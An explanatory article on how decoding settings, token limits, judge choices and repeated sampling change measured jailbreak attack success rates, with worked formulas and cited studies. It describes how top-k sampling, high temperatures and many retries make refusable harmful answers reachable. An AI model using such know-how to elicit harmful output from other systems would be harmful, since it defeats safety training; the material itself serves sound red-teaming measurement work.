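# How decoding settings and output length limits distort measured jailbreak success rates

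## What a jailbreak success rate measures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Researchers who test models for jailbreaks usually summarize their results with the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests for which a judge counts the model's output as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model. Developers use the ASR to compare models and to check whether a new defence helps, and inventors of jailbreaks use it to compare their methods with older ones.

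A jailbreak success rate depends on the model, the jailbreak and the tester's settings. The tester decides whether the model always writes its most probable next word or draws words at random, how many answers to collect for each request, and where to cut the answers off. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats such settings as part of the configuration of the system under test. Two testers who choose different settings can get different percentages from the same model and the same requests.

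### How a model writes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text. An unusual pick early on can therefore change the rest of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens.

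Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token at each step. The same prompt therefore yields the same answer every time, apart from small variations that *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) attributes partly to floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer as a whole if that answer begins with a less likely token.

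The alternative is sampling, in which the decoder draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature is a number that flattens or sharpens those probabilities before the draw. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the 2019 paper that introduced top-p sampling, gives the formula, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) writes the score of token l as u_l and the temperature as t:

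probability of token l = exp(u_l / t) ÷ the sum of exp(u / t) over all tokens

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, and the highest-scoring token begins a refusal. At temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of 67%, and the others have 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the refusal token's probability to 87%, while raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so testers also call greedy decoding "temperature 0", although the formula would require dividing by zero.

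Two further settings exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. In the example at temperature 1, k = 2 drops the third token and raises the refusal token's probability from 67% to 73%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps two tokens at temperature 1, because their probabilities of 67% and 24% sum to 91%. At temperature 2 the top two sum to only 81%, so it keeps all three. Either setting can rule out a continuation that plain sampling would occasionally produce.

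A model stops writing when it picks a special end-of-turn token, which marks the answer as complete, or when it reaches the token limit, the maximum number of tokens the tester allows. If it reaches the limit first, the tester gets only a fragment. The term "token limit" also covers letting the model finish but showing the judge only the first part of the answer. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for judging the full answer up to the end-of-turn token, because users of a chat product mostly read uncut answers.

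### From request to percentage

A jailbreak test begins with a list of requests that models should refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a jailbreak method turns each request into a test prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. For a baseline, the tester sends the requests unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed.

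The formula in wide use comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark with 510 harmful behaviours that a model should not exhibit. For one behaviour y, an attack method g and a target model f, they define

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

x₁ to x_N are the N test prompts that the attack method produced for the behaviour. T is the number of tokens the model generates, and f_T(xᵢ) is the resulting answer to prompt xᵢ. The judge is a classifier c that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With one test prompt per behaviour, averaging over the behaviours gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

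The notation f_T(x) makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt and T. That holds only under greedy decoding, which Mazeika and colleagues assumed, following earlier work, "to improve evaluation efficiency". Greedy decoding removes chance, so each prompt either works or fails, and one answer per prompt is enough. T must still be chosen, and Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512 after finding that answer length could move the ASR by up to 30% under older judges. Beyer and colleagues call greedy decoding the dominant setup in research on the robustness of language models, and they object that deployed chatbots sample their answers.

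Under sampling, the term inside the sum is random. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four models under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed (the starting number for the random draws) and had a judge label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight compliant ones. A benchmark that sampled one answer would have recorded only one of these outcomes. The per-query rate is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. For that request, it was about 40% over Larsen's mix of settings, or 85% if partial answers count as harmful.

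### Three kinds of judge

That last gap, between 40% and 85%, comes entirely from the definition of success. Judges fall into three broad kinds, depending on how they define it.

The oldest judge, and the one that needs the least computation, is a program that searches the answer for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that such a program never checks whether the answer addresses the request. They tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, its attack success rate was 96.0% under phrase matching and 2.7% when a language model scored the answers with a rubric. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English, and phrase matching counted them as successes because they contained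 no refusal phrase.

A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled answers to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. For most behaviours, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on labels from GPT-4. The classifier agreed with human labels on about 93% of a validation set, against 70% for refusal matching. Their criteria exclude vague or very short instances of the harmful behaviour, but accept answers that include warnings if the behaviour is also present. An answer also counts if the model clearly tried and failed, for example by writing malicious code with errors. They count failed attempts so that the measure reflects the strength of a model's safeguards rather than its skill.

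Souly and colleagues took the opposite view of failed attempts. An attacker wants usable information, and they found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so an answer can be willing and worthless. Their judge, StrongREJECT, is of the third kind: a language model with a scoring rubric. It receives the request, the answer and written instructions, reasons about the answer, and then gives three ratings, which combine into a score:

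score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

The refusal rating r is 1 if the answer refuses and 0 otherwise, so any refusal makes the score 0. The ratings s and c measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. This c is not the classifier c in the HarmBench formula. The sum of s and c runs from 2 to 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliant answer with s = 4 and c = 5 scores 7/8, or 0.875. A compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales scores 0, the same as a refusal.

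Turning graded scores into a success rate requires a cut-off. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure of the model's safeguards and also uses a stricter threshold of 0.5 or more. Nguyen and colleagues require more than 0.5. An answer rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25, which counts as a success only under the loosest rule. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, which counts as a success under every rule except Nguyen and colleagues'. Middling ratings are not unusual, so two papers that both cite StrongREJECT may count different answers as successes.

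### Four quantities behind one percentage

We can say that an ASR understates or overstates harm only after naming the harm it is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimate, in this case the ASR, and the target quantity that the reader wants to know. They liken careless use of ASRs to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would make each estimate more precise, but the two would still measure different quantities. Random error is a separate problem and can also be large. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts leave a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%.

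A jailbreak success rate can refer to at least four quantities. The simplest is the per-query rate, which is how often a user who asks once gets a harmful answer when the product samples at its normal settings, averaged over the requests. A benchmark that samples one answer per request at those settings estimates this rate without bias, although Larsen notes that the single answer to any one request may be a lucky refusal or a rare failure.

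A user who meets a refusal can ask again, so the relevant measure for that user is success within k attempts, or ASR@k. This is the share of requests for which the judge labels at least one of k answers harmful. ASR@k can only rise as k increases, so a reported rate means little without the value of k. It also assumes that the user is free to keep trying. Beyer and colleagues observe that a provider could detect and filter a long run of nearly identical queries, which makes a large k less realistic for some products than for a model on the attacker's own computer.

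Someone who passes a jailbreak prompt on to others, or builds a tool around it, needs it to work nearly every time. All-of-k consistency is a strict measure of this reliability, counting a prompt as successful only if the judge labels all k repetitions harmful. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, similarly separates the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, which suits the search for a solution, from the chance that all k succeed, which suits a service that customers depend on. The gap between the two can be wide for jailbreaks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took text prompts that had each produced a harmful answer during a long series of attempts, sent them again at temperature 1, and found that they worked only about 30% of the time on average.

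Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, use all-of-k consistency as their main measure because, they argue, the usual count treats a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works all ten times. They apply the measure both to k fresh answers from the model and to k repeated verdicts from the judge. The first use measures how reliable the prompt is, but the second may measure only how consistent the judge is.

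The last quantity is whether a harmful answer is reachable at all. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, define this formally as whether, for a given model, prompt, decoding strategy and judge, there is any answer that the judge counts as a jailbreak and whose probability reaches a set threshold. Without a threshold, almost any text would count as reachable, because plain sampling gives every token some probability. They lower the threshold for longer answers, which are individually less probable. Under greedy decoding the question is trivial, because only one answer is possible. With top-k sampling and k = 10, there are up to 10²⁰ possible answers of twenty tokens, too many to check. A search can therefore prove that a harmful answer is reachable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none is. Much red teaming (the deliberate search for a system's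 flaws) aims to find such an answer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of "existence proof" that need not yield a rate.

One measurement can be too low for one of these quantities and too high for another. Across its experiments, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found average success rates of 16.43% for greedy answers and 14.07% for single sampled answers, with no significant difference between them. Take the round figure of 14%, from one sampled answer to each of 100 requests, and imagine two models that could both have produced it. Model A gives a harmful answer 40% of the time to 35 of the requests and never to the other 65. Model B gives a harmful answer every time to 14 requests and never to the other 86. With independent draws and a judge that makes no mistakes, the expected results are:

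| Target quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in one ordinary answer | 14% | 14% |
| Success within ten attempts | about 35% | 14% |
| All ten attempts harmful | almost 0% | 14% |
| Harmful answer reachable at all | 35% | 14% |

For model A, the probability that ten attempts at one of the 35 weak requests all fail is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so a persistent user gets a harmful answer to nearly every one of them. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand. The measured 14% is correct for a user who asks once, less than half the true rate for a user who asks ten times, and far too high for someone who needs a prompt that always works. For model B, 14% is correct for all three users. A tester who samples one answer per request cannot tell the two models apart.

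## One greedy answer compared with one sampled answer

Many benchmarks record a single answer to each request. Greedy decoding produces only one of an enormous number of possible answers, and a user of a product that samples will usually get a different one. The greedy answer may be a refusal when many sampled answers comply, or the reverse, so switching between greedy decoding and a single sampled answer can raise or lower the ASR.

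### Why the error can go either way

Suppose a prompt has only two possible first tokens, one that always leads to a refusal and one that always leads to a harmful answer. The prompt's per-query rate is then the probability of the harmful first token. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable token, so it turns every rate below 50% into 0% and every rate above 50% into 100%.

Take a benchmark of ten prompts with different rates, the mixed set. At temperature 1, seven prompts have a per-query rate of 0.02, two have a rate of 0.3 and one has a rate of 0.9. Greedy decoding succeeds only on the prompt at 0.9, which gives an ASR of 10%. With one sampled answer per prompt, the expected ASR is the average of the rates:

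(7 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 10 = 16.4%

Greedy decoding understates the success rate for a user who asks once by 6.4 points. It misses 0.74 expected successes on the nine prompts with success probabilities below one half and counts 0.1 too many on the prompt at 0.9, for a net shortfall of 0.64 successes across the ten prompts.

If all ten prompts instead have a success rate of 0.6, greedy decoding succeeds on every one, for an ASR of 100%, while the sampled average is 60%. Greedy decoding therefore understates ASR when many prompts have low but nonzero rates, and overstates it when many have rates a little above one half. The two methods nearly agree when every rate is close to 0 or 1.

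The gap also depends on the temperature. With only two tokens, a temperature of T raises the odds of the harmful token to the power 1/T. A rate of 0.3 at temperature 1 means odds of 3 to 7. It falls to about 0.16 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 0.40 at temperature 2. The same calculation for every prompt gives these expected ASRs:

| Decoding | Mixed set | Uniform set |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10% | 100% |
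| Temperature 0.5 | 13.0% | 69.2% |
| Temperature 1 | 16.4% | 60.0% |
| Temperature 2 | 24.2% | 55.1% |

A higher temperature moves every rate towards 50%, which raises the ASR of the mixed set and lowers that of the uniform set. If harm increases with temperature on one benchmark, it may not on another.

With more than two possible openings, the greedy answer can even be the opposite of most sampled answers. If a refusal token has a probability of 40% and two compliant openings have 30% each, the greedy answer is a refusal although 60% of sampled answers are harmful. Real refusals often share a stock opening. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, began with the words "I'm sorry, but I". Compliant answers probably open in more varied ways, which would tilt greedy decoding towards refusal.

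Sampling one answer per prompt avoids this bias, but the result is noisy. For the mixed set, the standard deviation of the measured ASR is about 8 points, which is more than the greedy error of 6.4 points. On any one run of such a small benchmark, the greedy result may well be closer to 16.4% than the sampled result. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points, but the greedy error is still 6.4 points.

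### Early results

Two papers from 2023 give opposite impressions of how much decoding matters. *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, reran its three strongest jailbreaks against GPT-4 at temperature 1, with five samples for each prompt. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded in 84%, 76% and 74% of answers. The ranking and the success rates were "qualitatively the same" as under greedy decoding.

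The other paper was *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, by Huang, Gupta and colleagues. According to Howard and colleagues, it showed that changing the temperature and similar settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful answers in models with safety training. The attack needed no special wording in the prompt.

Both results can be right. A jailbreak that succeeds in 84% of sampled answers probably has many prompts with success rates near 1, where greedy and sampled answers rarely differ in outcome. A model that refuses almost everything under greedy decoding has an ASR near 0, so sampling can hardly lower it.

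### How often the outcome changes between runs

Larsen measured how often repeated runs of the same request end differently on four models: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. These models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larsen took the 876 requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent them without any jailbreak.

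The twenty runs of each request consisted of five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, labelled all 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or compliance. A request "flips" if its answers do not all get the same label. These are the shares of requests that flipped among the five runs at each temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
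|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Across all twenty runs, the share of requests that flipped at least once ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 to 27.7% for Qwen 3.

A flip means that a test with one answer could have recorded a different outcome. It does not show whether the average moves up or down. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped across the twenty runs. Some flips are only between a refusal and a partial answer. The share falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

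Instability also varied by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, and the models complied with them 45.9% of the time. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Greedy and sampled results can therefore differ more on a benchmark with many copyright requests than on one about self-harm.

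Compliance did not rise with flipping. It was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. That is possible, since the study switched off top-k and top-p and left every improbable token available, but Larsen did not measure coherence. Another explanation, based on the uniform set, is that models less often grant requests they usually grant at low temperatures as the temperature rises. Some compliant answers may also have become partial ones.

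### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding uses no random draw, so the five seeds at temperature 0 are five repetitions of the same run. Even so, the outcome flipped for 5% to 12% of requests.

The hardware is part of the cause. A graphics processor rounds its intermediate results, so the order in which it adds numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on which other requests it is handling. Token scores can therefore differ very slightly from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

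Across Larsen's five greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Qwen's label changed on only 9.2% of requests, so most of the differences in its text did not affect the label.

Howard and colleagues had the same problem with newer models. In their system, a greedy answer could change depending on whether the software had cached its earlier work on the prompt. A second greedy run began differently from the first for 23 prompts, all on two newer Qwen models.

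The judge also causes flips. Larsen's Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could give the same text different labels. Where all five greedy answers to a request were identical, the judge gave them mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests with Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. The true number may be higher, because the check covers only requests with five identical answers.

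### What agreement with a majority label measures

Larsen also reports that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the "ground truth" for its request 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per request for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures.

The 98.7% figure measures how repeatable greedy decoding is, not how accurate greedy testing is. The ground truth at each temperature is the most common label among the five runs at that temperature, so at temperature 0 each greedy answer is compared with a set of five greedy answers that includes it. If four of the five runs are refusals, a run picked at random matches the most common label four times in five. The average agreement is therefore the average share of runs that carry the most common label. A greedy answer can be perfectly repeatable and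 still differ from most of what the model produces at temperature 1. In the uniform set, repeated greedy runs would always agree but would overstate the sampled average by 40 points.

A majority label over sampled answers has the same weakness. With enough samples, a prompt with a per-query rate of 0.3 is labeled "refusal", although three in ten answers are harmful. Majority labels would give the mixed set an ASR of 10%, the same as the greedy result, however many answers the tester collected. To estimate the success rate for a user who asks once, the tester has to average the individual outcomes.

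### Greedy answers against a thousand samples

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) compares greedy answers with the distribution of answers the model could give, usually by drawing 1,024 samples per question. Most of its experiments concern unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Jailbreak testing has the same measurement problem, because in both cases the tester wants to know whether the model still produces something that its training was supposed to suppress.

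One of the models Scholten and colleagues tested was a version of Llama 2 that had been made to unlearn the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had worked. From the samples, they calculated an upper limit, at 99% confidence, on the probability that the next answer to a question would be a leak. The limit exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

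An upper limit is set above the observed leak rate, but that margin accounts for little of the 10%. With 1,024 samples and no leaks, the limit would be 0.45%, and it reaches 10% only when about 80 of the samples leak. So for more than a third of the questions, the model still gave the right answer fairly often under sampling.

The second experiment used questions about 200 invented authors and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's wording overlaps with the original answer. The greedy score matched the average over the samples for two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the material the model should keep. The samples still varied considerably around their average, so some leaked more than the greedy score indicated.

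The match between greedy and sampled results is easier to understand with a graded score. If sampled answers to a question average 0.3, a greedy answer can also score 0.3. With a yes-or-no judge, a greedy answer to one prompt can only score 0 or 1, so greedy and sampled results agree only if the errors on different prompts happen to cancel. Even with graded scores, Scholten and colleagues found pairs of unlearning methods that had identical greedy scores on one question but substantially different distributions over 1,024 samples.

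They then tested three older open models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B) on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. A classifier gave each answer a probability of being harmful. For each model they plotted the scores for one example request, and in all three cases the average over the samples was higher than the greedy score. For the full set of requests they reported upper limits, which are never zero, even for a request with no harmful samples. The experiment is good evidence that a model can refuse a request under greedy decoding and still give harmful answers when sampled, but it doesn't show how many points the ASR of the whole benchmark would move.

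### Top-k, top-p and what a search can reach

The most striking figures on decoding come from Lin and colleagues, whose program searches for harmful answers. The program first samples ten answers to a prompt. If none is harmful, it builds a tree of partial answers, scores them by how promising they look, and extends the best ones first, for up to ten minutes per prompt. They report the share of 128 harmful prompts for which the program found at least one harmful answer that was probable enough to count.

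The program found a harmful answer for 24.22% of the prompts when Llama 3.1 8B used its default settings (top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and temperature 0.6). With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90% of the prompts, whether k was 5, 10 or 20.

The gap arises because the two methods cut off improbable tokens differently. Suppose a refusal token has a probability of 95%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only that token, so the model is certain to begin with a refusal. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps four more tokens, however improbable they are, and the model can begin with any of them.

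These figures measure whether a harmful answer is reachable, not how often one appears. In the example, top-k sampling would still begin with the refusal token at least 95% of the time. A user who asked once would see little difference between the two methods, although the search would find a harmful answer under one and perhaps not under the other.

In Lin and colleagues' tests at the default settings, plain sampling found harmful answers for 11.7% of the prompts, about half as many as their search found with the same budget of tokens. The search's success rate also depends on how improbable an answer may be. It was 12.50% when the program accepted only answers at least as probable as a typical answer of the same length, and 31.25% when it accepted answers up to a hundred million times less probable.

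Lin and colleagues also compared the search with greedy decoding on prompts from two published jailbreak methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, greedy answers succeeded on 25.00% of the prompts and the search on 39.06%. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 13.28% and 46.88%. They conclude that greedy testing severely underestimates vulnerability, which is fair if a model counts as vulnerable whenever a search can find a harmful answer. The comparison can't show that one greedy answer succeeds less often than one sampled answer, because the search keeps the best of many candidates. In a test of the search's efficiency, the program evaluated nearly 10,000 texts per prompt.

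Huang, Gupta and colleagues suggested that safety training may fit a model too closely to its default decoding settings. Lin and colleagues see support for this idea in 30 of the 128 prompts, for which the program found no harmful answer under Llama 3.1 8B's defaults but found one under the alternatives. However, the default search ran out of time on 69.53% of the prompts, and it finished without finding a harmful answer on only 8. The search was therefore unfinished for at least 22 of the 30 prompts, and with more time it might have found a harmful answer under the default settings too.

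### Why very high temperatures can lower the ASR

In the two-token example, a higher temperature can only move a prompt's rate towards 50%. A real vocabulary also contains a vast number of tokens that make no sense in context, and a high temperature raises their combined probability too.

Suppose one token fits the context and scores 16 points higher than each of 100,000 tokens that do not. The fitting token's probability is 98.9% at temperature 1, 30% at temperature 1.5 and 2.9% at temperature 2. At the two higher temperatures, each of the other tokens is still very improbable, but there are so many that the model usually samples one of them, and the text soon turns into gibberish.

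Top-p sampling gives little protection here. At temperature 2, it keeps about 90,000 of the unsuitable tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9. Top-k sampling with k = 20 keeps only 19 of them, which brings the fitting token's probability back to 99.4%.

Howard and colleagues observed this when they sampled from Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p setting of 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They then switched that model to another method of excluding improbable tokens, which kept the text coherent. The six other models in their study had a default top-k limit of 20 or 64 and remained mostly coherent at temperature 2, as expected from the calculation.

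A judge that checks for harmful content should count gibberish as a failed attack, because it contains no usable instructions. With such a judge, the measured ASR can rise with temperature at first, as refusals weaken, and then fall as the text breaks down. A low ASR at a very high temperature does not indicate better safeguards, because the model would fail at harmless requests too. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a success, so the same broken answers raise the ASR.

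### How large the shift is for a single answer

The most direct comparison of greedy and sampled answers also comes from Howard and colleagues. They gave seven open models 1,300 requests that the models should refuse: 100 from JailbreakBench, 200 from XSTest and 1,000 from WildJailbreak. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. For every request they compared one greedy answer with the average over ten answers sampled at temperature 2, the highest they tested. The refusal rates on the WildJailbreak requests, which they used in plain form without a jailbreak, were as follows:

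| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | −2.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | −9.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | −1.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | −6.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | −1.8 |

Seven models and three benchmarks make 21 comparisons. Sampling lowered the refusal rate in 18 of them, left it unchanged in one and raised it in two. The median change was a drop of 2.4 points, and the largest drop was 9.6 points, for Qwen 3.8.

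Not all of these lost refusals became harmful answers. Howard and colleagues counted gibberish as a failure to refuse, and Qwen 3.8 on WildJailbreak had the highest share of gibberish of any group, at 7.18%. Gibberish may therefore explain much of the largest drop in refusals.

Temperature 2 is also far above normal use. The default temperatures that Lin and colleagues list for eight open models run from 0.6 to 1.0. At temperature 1, models still refused between 94.0% and 99.7% of the requests that they refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model and the benchmark. At temperature 2, the range was 84.0% to 97.9%. These percentages leave out any requests that a model refused only under sampling.

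Sampling sometimes produces a refusal where greedy decoding produced an answer. Howard and colleagues tested a procedure that keeps a model's greedy refusals and samples a new response only where the greedy response was not a refusal. For Gemma 4 E2B on the XSTest requests, this raised the refusal rate from 83.5% to 86.2%. Ordinary sampling, which also loses some greedy refusals, gave 85.1%, so it added more refusals than it lost.

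For plain harmful requests to a model that refuses most of them, one greedy answer usually understates the harm in one sampled answer, typically by only a few points even at temperature 2. The mixed set, where most rates are low but not zero, shows this pattern. Larsen's low compliance at temperature 1.0 is an exception.

For jailbreak prompts, the evidence does not establish whether greedy decoding gives a higher or lower success rate than a single sampled answer. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports slightly higher averages for greedy decoding, but the difference is not significant. Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the tested model's temperature shifted the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. One likely reason is how attackers choose their prompts. If an attacker revises a prompt until the greedy answer is harmful, the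 final prompt may have a per-query rate only a little above one half, like those in the uniform set, and greedy decoding will then overstate how often it works.

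## How to calculate success within k attempts

A prompt fails within k attempts only if every attempt fails. If its per-query rate is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Otherwise at least one answer is harmful:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts, although the chance on each attempt stays at 1%. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 attempts.

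Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the next one's probability of success. This is the case when a user sends the same prompt again in a fresh conversation and the model samples its answer. Attempts are not independent when an attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt, because later attempts may then be more likely to succeed.

### Why averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer

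For a whole benchmark, ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the prompts. A tempting shortcut is to average the rates first and put the result into the formula. The mixed set of ten prompts from the previous section has seven rates of 0.02, two of 0.3 and one of 0.9, with an average of 0.164. The shortcut goes wrong as soon as k exceeds 1:

| Attempts | Correct ASR@k | From the average rate |
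|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 42.2% | 83.3% |
| 50 | 74.5% | 99.99% |
| 200 | 98.8% | 100% |

Within 50 attempts, the three stronger prompts almost certainly succeed, and each of the seven weak ones has a 63.6% chance of succeeding. The correct figure is therefore (7 × 0.636 + 3) ÷ 10, or 74.5%. The shortcut in effect counts the strong prompts' extra successes as if they came from the weak ones. The prompt with a per-attempt success rate of 0.9 yields about 45 harmful answers in 50 attempts, but ASR@50 counts that prompt only once.

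The shortcut is exact only when all the prompts have the same success rate. Otherwise it overstates ASR@k, and the error grows as the rates differ more.

Averaging success rates within a single request is valid if the attacker writes a new random variant of the prompt for each attempt. Every attempt then has the same chance of drawing a strong variant, so p is the average success rate over the variants.

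### Using every stored answer

The direct way to measure ASR@k is to sample k answers per request and check whether any of them is harmful. The result is right on average but noisy. A better estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where success meant that a generated program passed its tests. The tester samples M answers to a request, with M at least as large as k, counts the b answers that the judge labels harmful, and calculates

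estimated success within k attempts = 1 − C(M − b, k) ÷ C(M, k)

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from the M stored ones, and C(M − b, k) is the number of those choices that contain no harmful answer. If fewer than k of the stored answers are harmless, every choice includes a harmful one, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark's ASR@k is the average of these estimates over the requests.

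Suppose a tester has stored five answers, one of them harmful, and wants the success rate within two attempts. The five answers form ten pairs, and six of the pairs leave out the harmful answer. The estimate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

The estimator is unbiased because any k of the M answers are a fair sample of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such samples. A tester who collects a single batch of k sees only one such sample. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for one prompt, the variance of that single-batch result is (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k). With p = 0.02 and k = 50, the standard deviation is 48 percentage points around a true value of 63.6%. The estimator reduces it to 30 points with 100 stored answers, whereas splitting those answers into two separate batches of 50 and averaging the results would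 reduce it only to 34. The stored answers also yield ASR@k for every smaller k without further sampling.

Putting the measured rate b/M into the formula for one prompt gives 1 − 0.8², or 36%, in the five-answer example, instead of 40%. This calculation treats the two attempts as draws with replacement, so the same harmless answer can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues found that this plug-in estimate is consistently too low, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when M is more than five times k. For the prompt with p = 0.02, 100 stored answers and k = 50, the estimate averages about 55%, almost 9 points below the true value.

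Both mistakes change how much the success rate p varies across prompts. Success within k attempts rises steeply with p at first and then levels off, so any spread in p lowers the average success within k attempts. Averaging the rates across prompts first removes real spread and makes the result too high, while plugging in measured rates adds spread from chance and makes it too low.

### Forecasting more attempts than the tester has made

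The stored-answer estimator works only up to k = M. Measuring success within 1,000 attempts on 159 requests requires 159,000 answers for each combination of model and jailbreak, so several groups have tried to forecast ASR@k from fewer answers.

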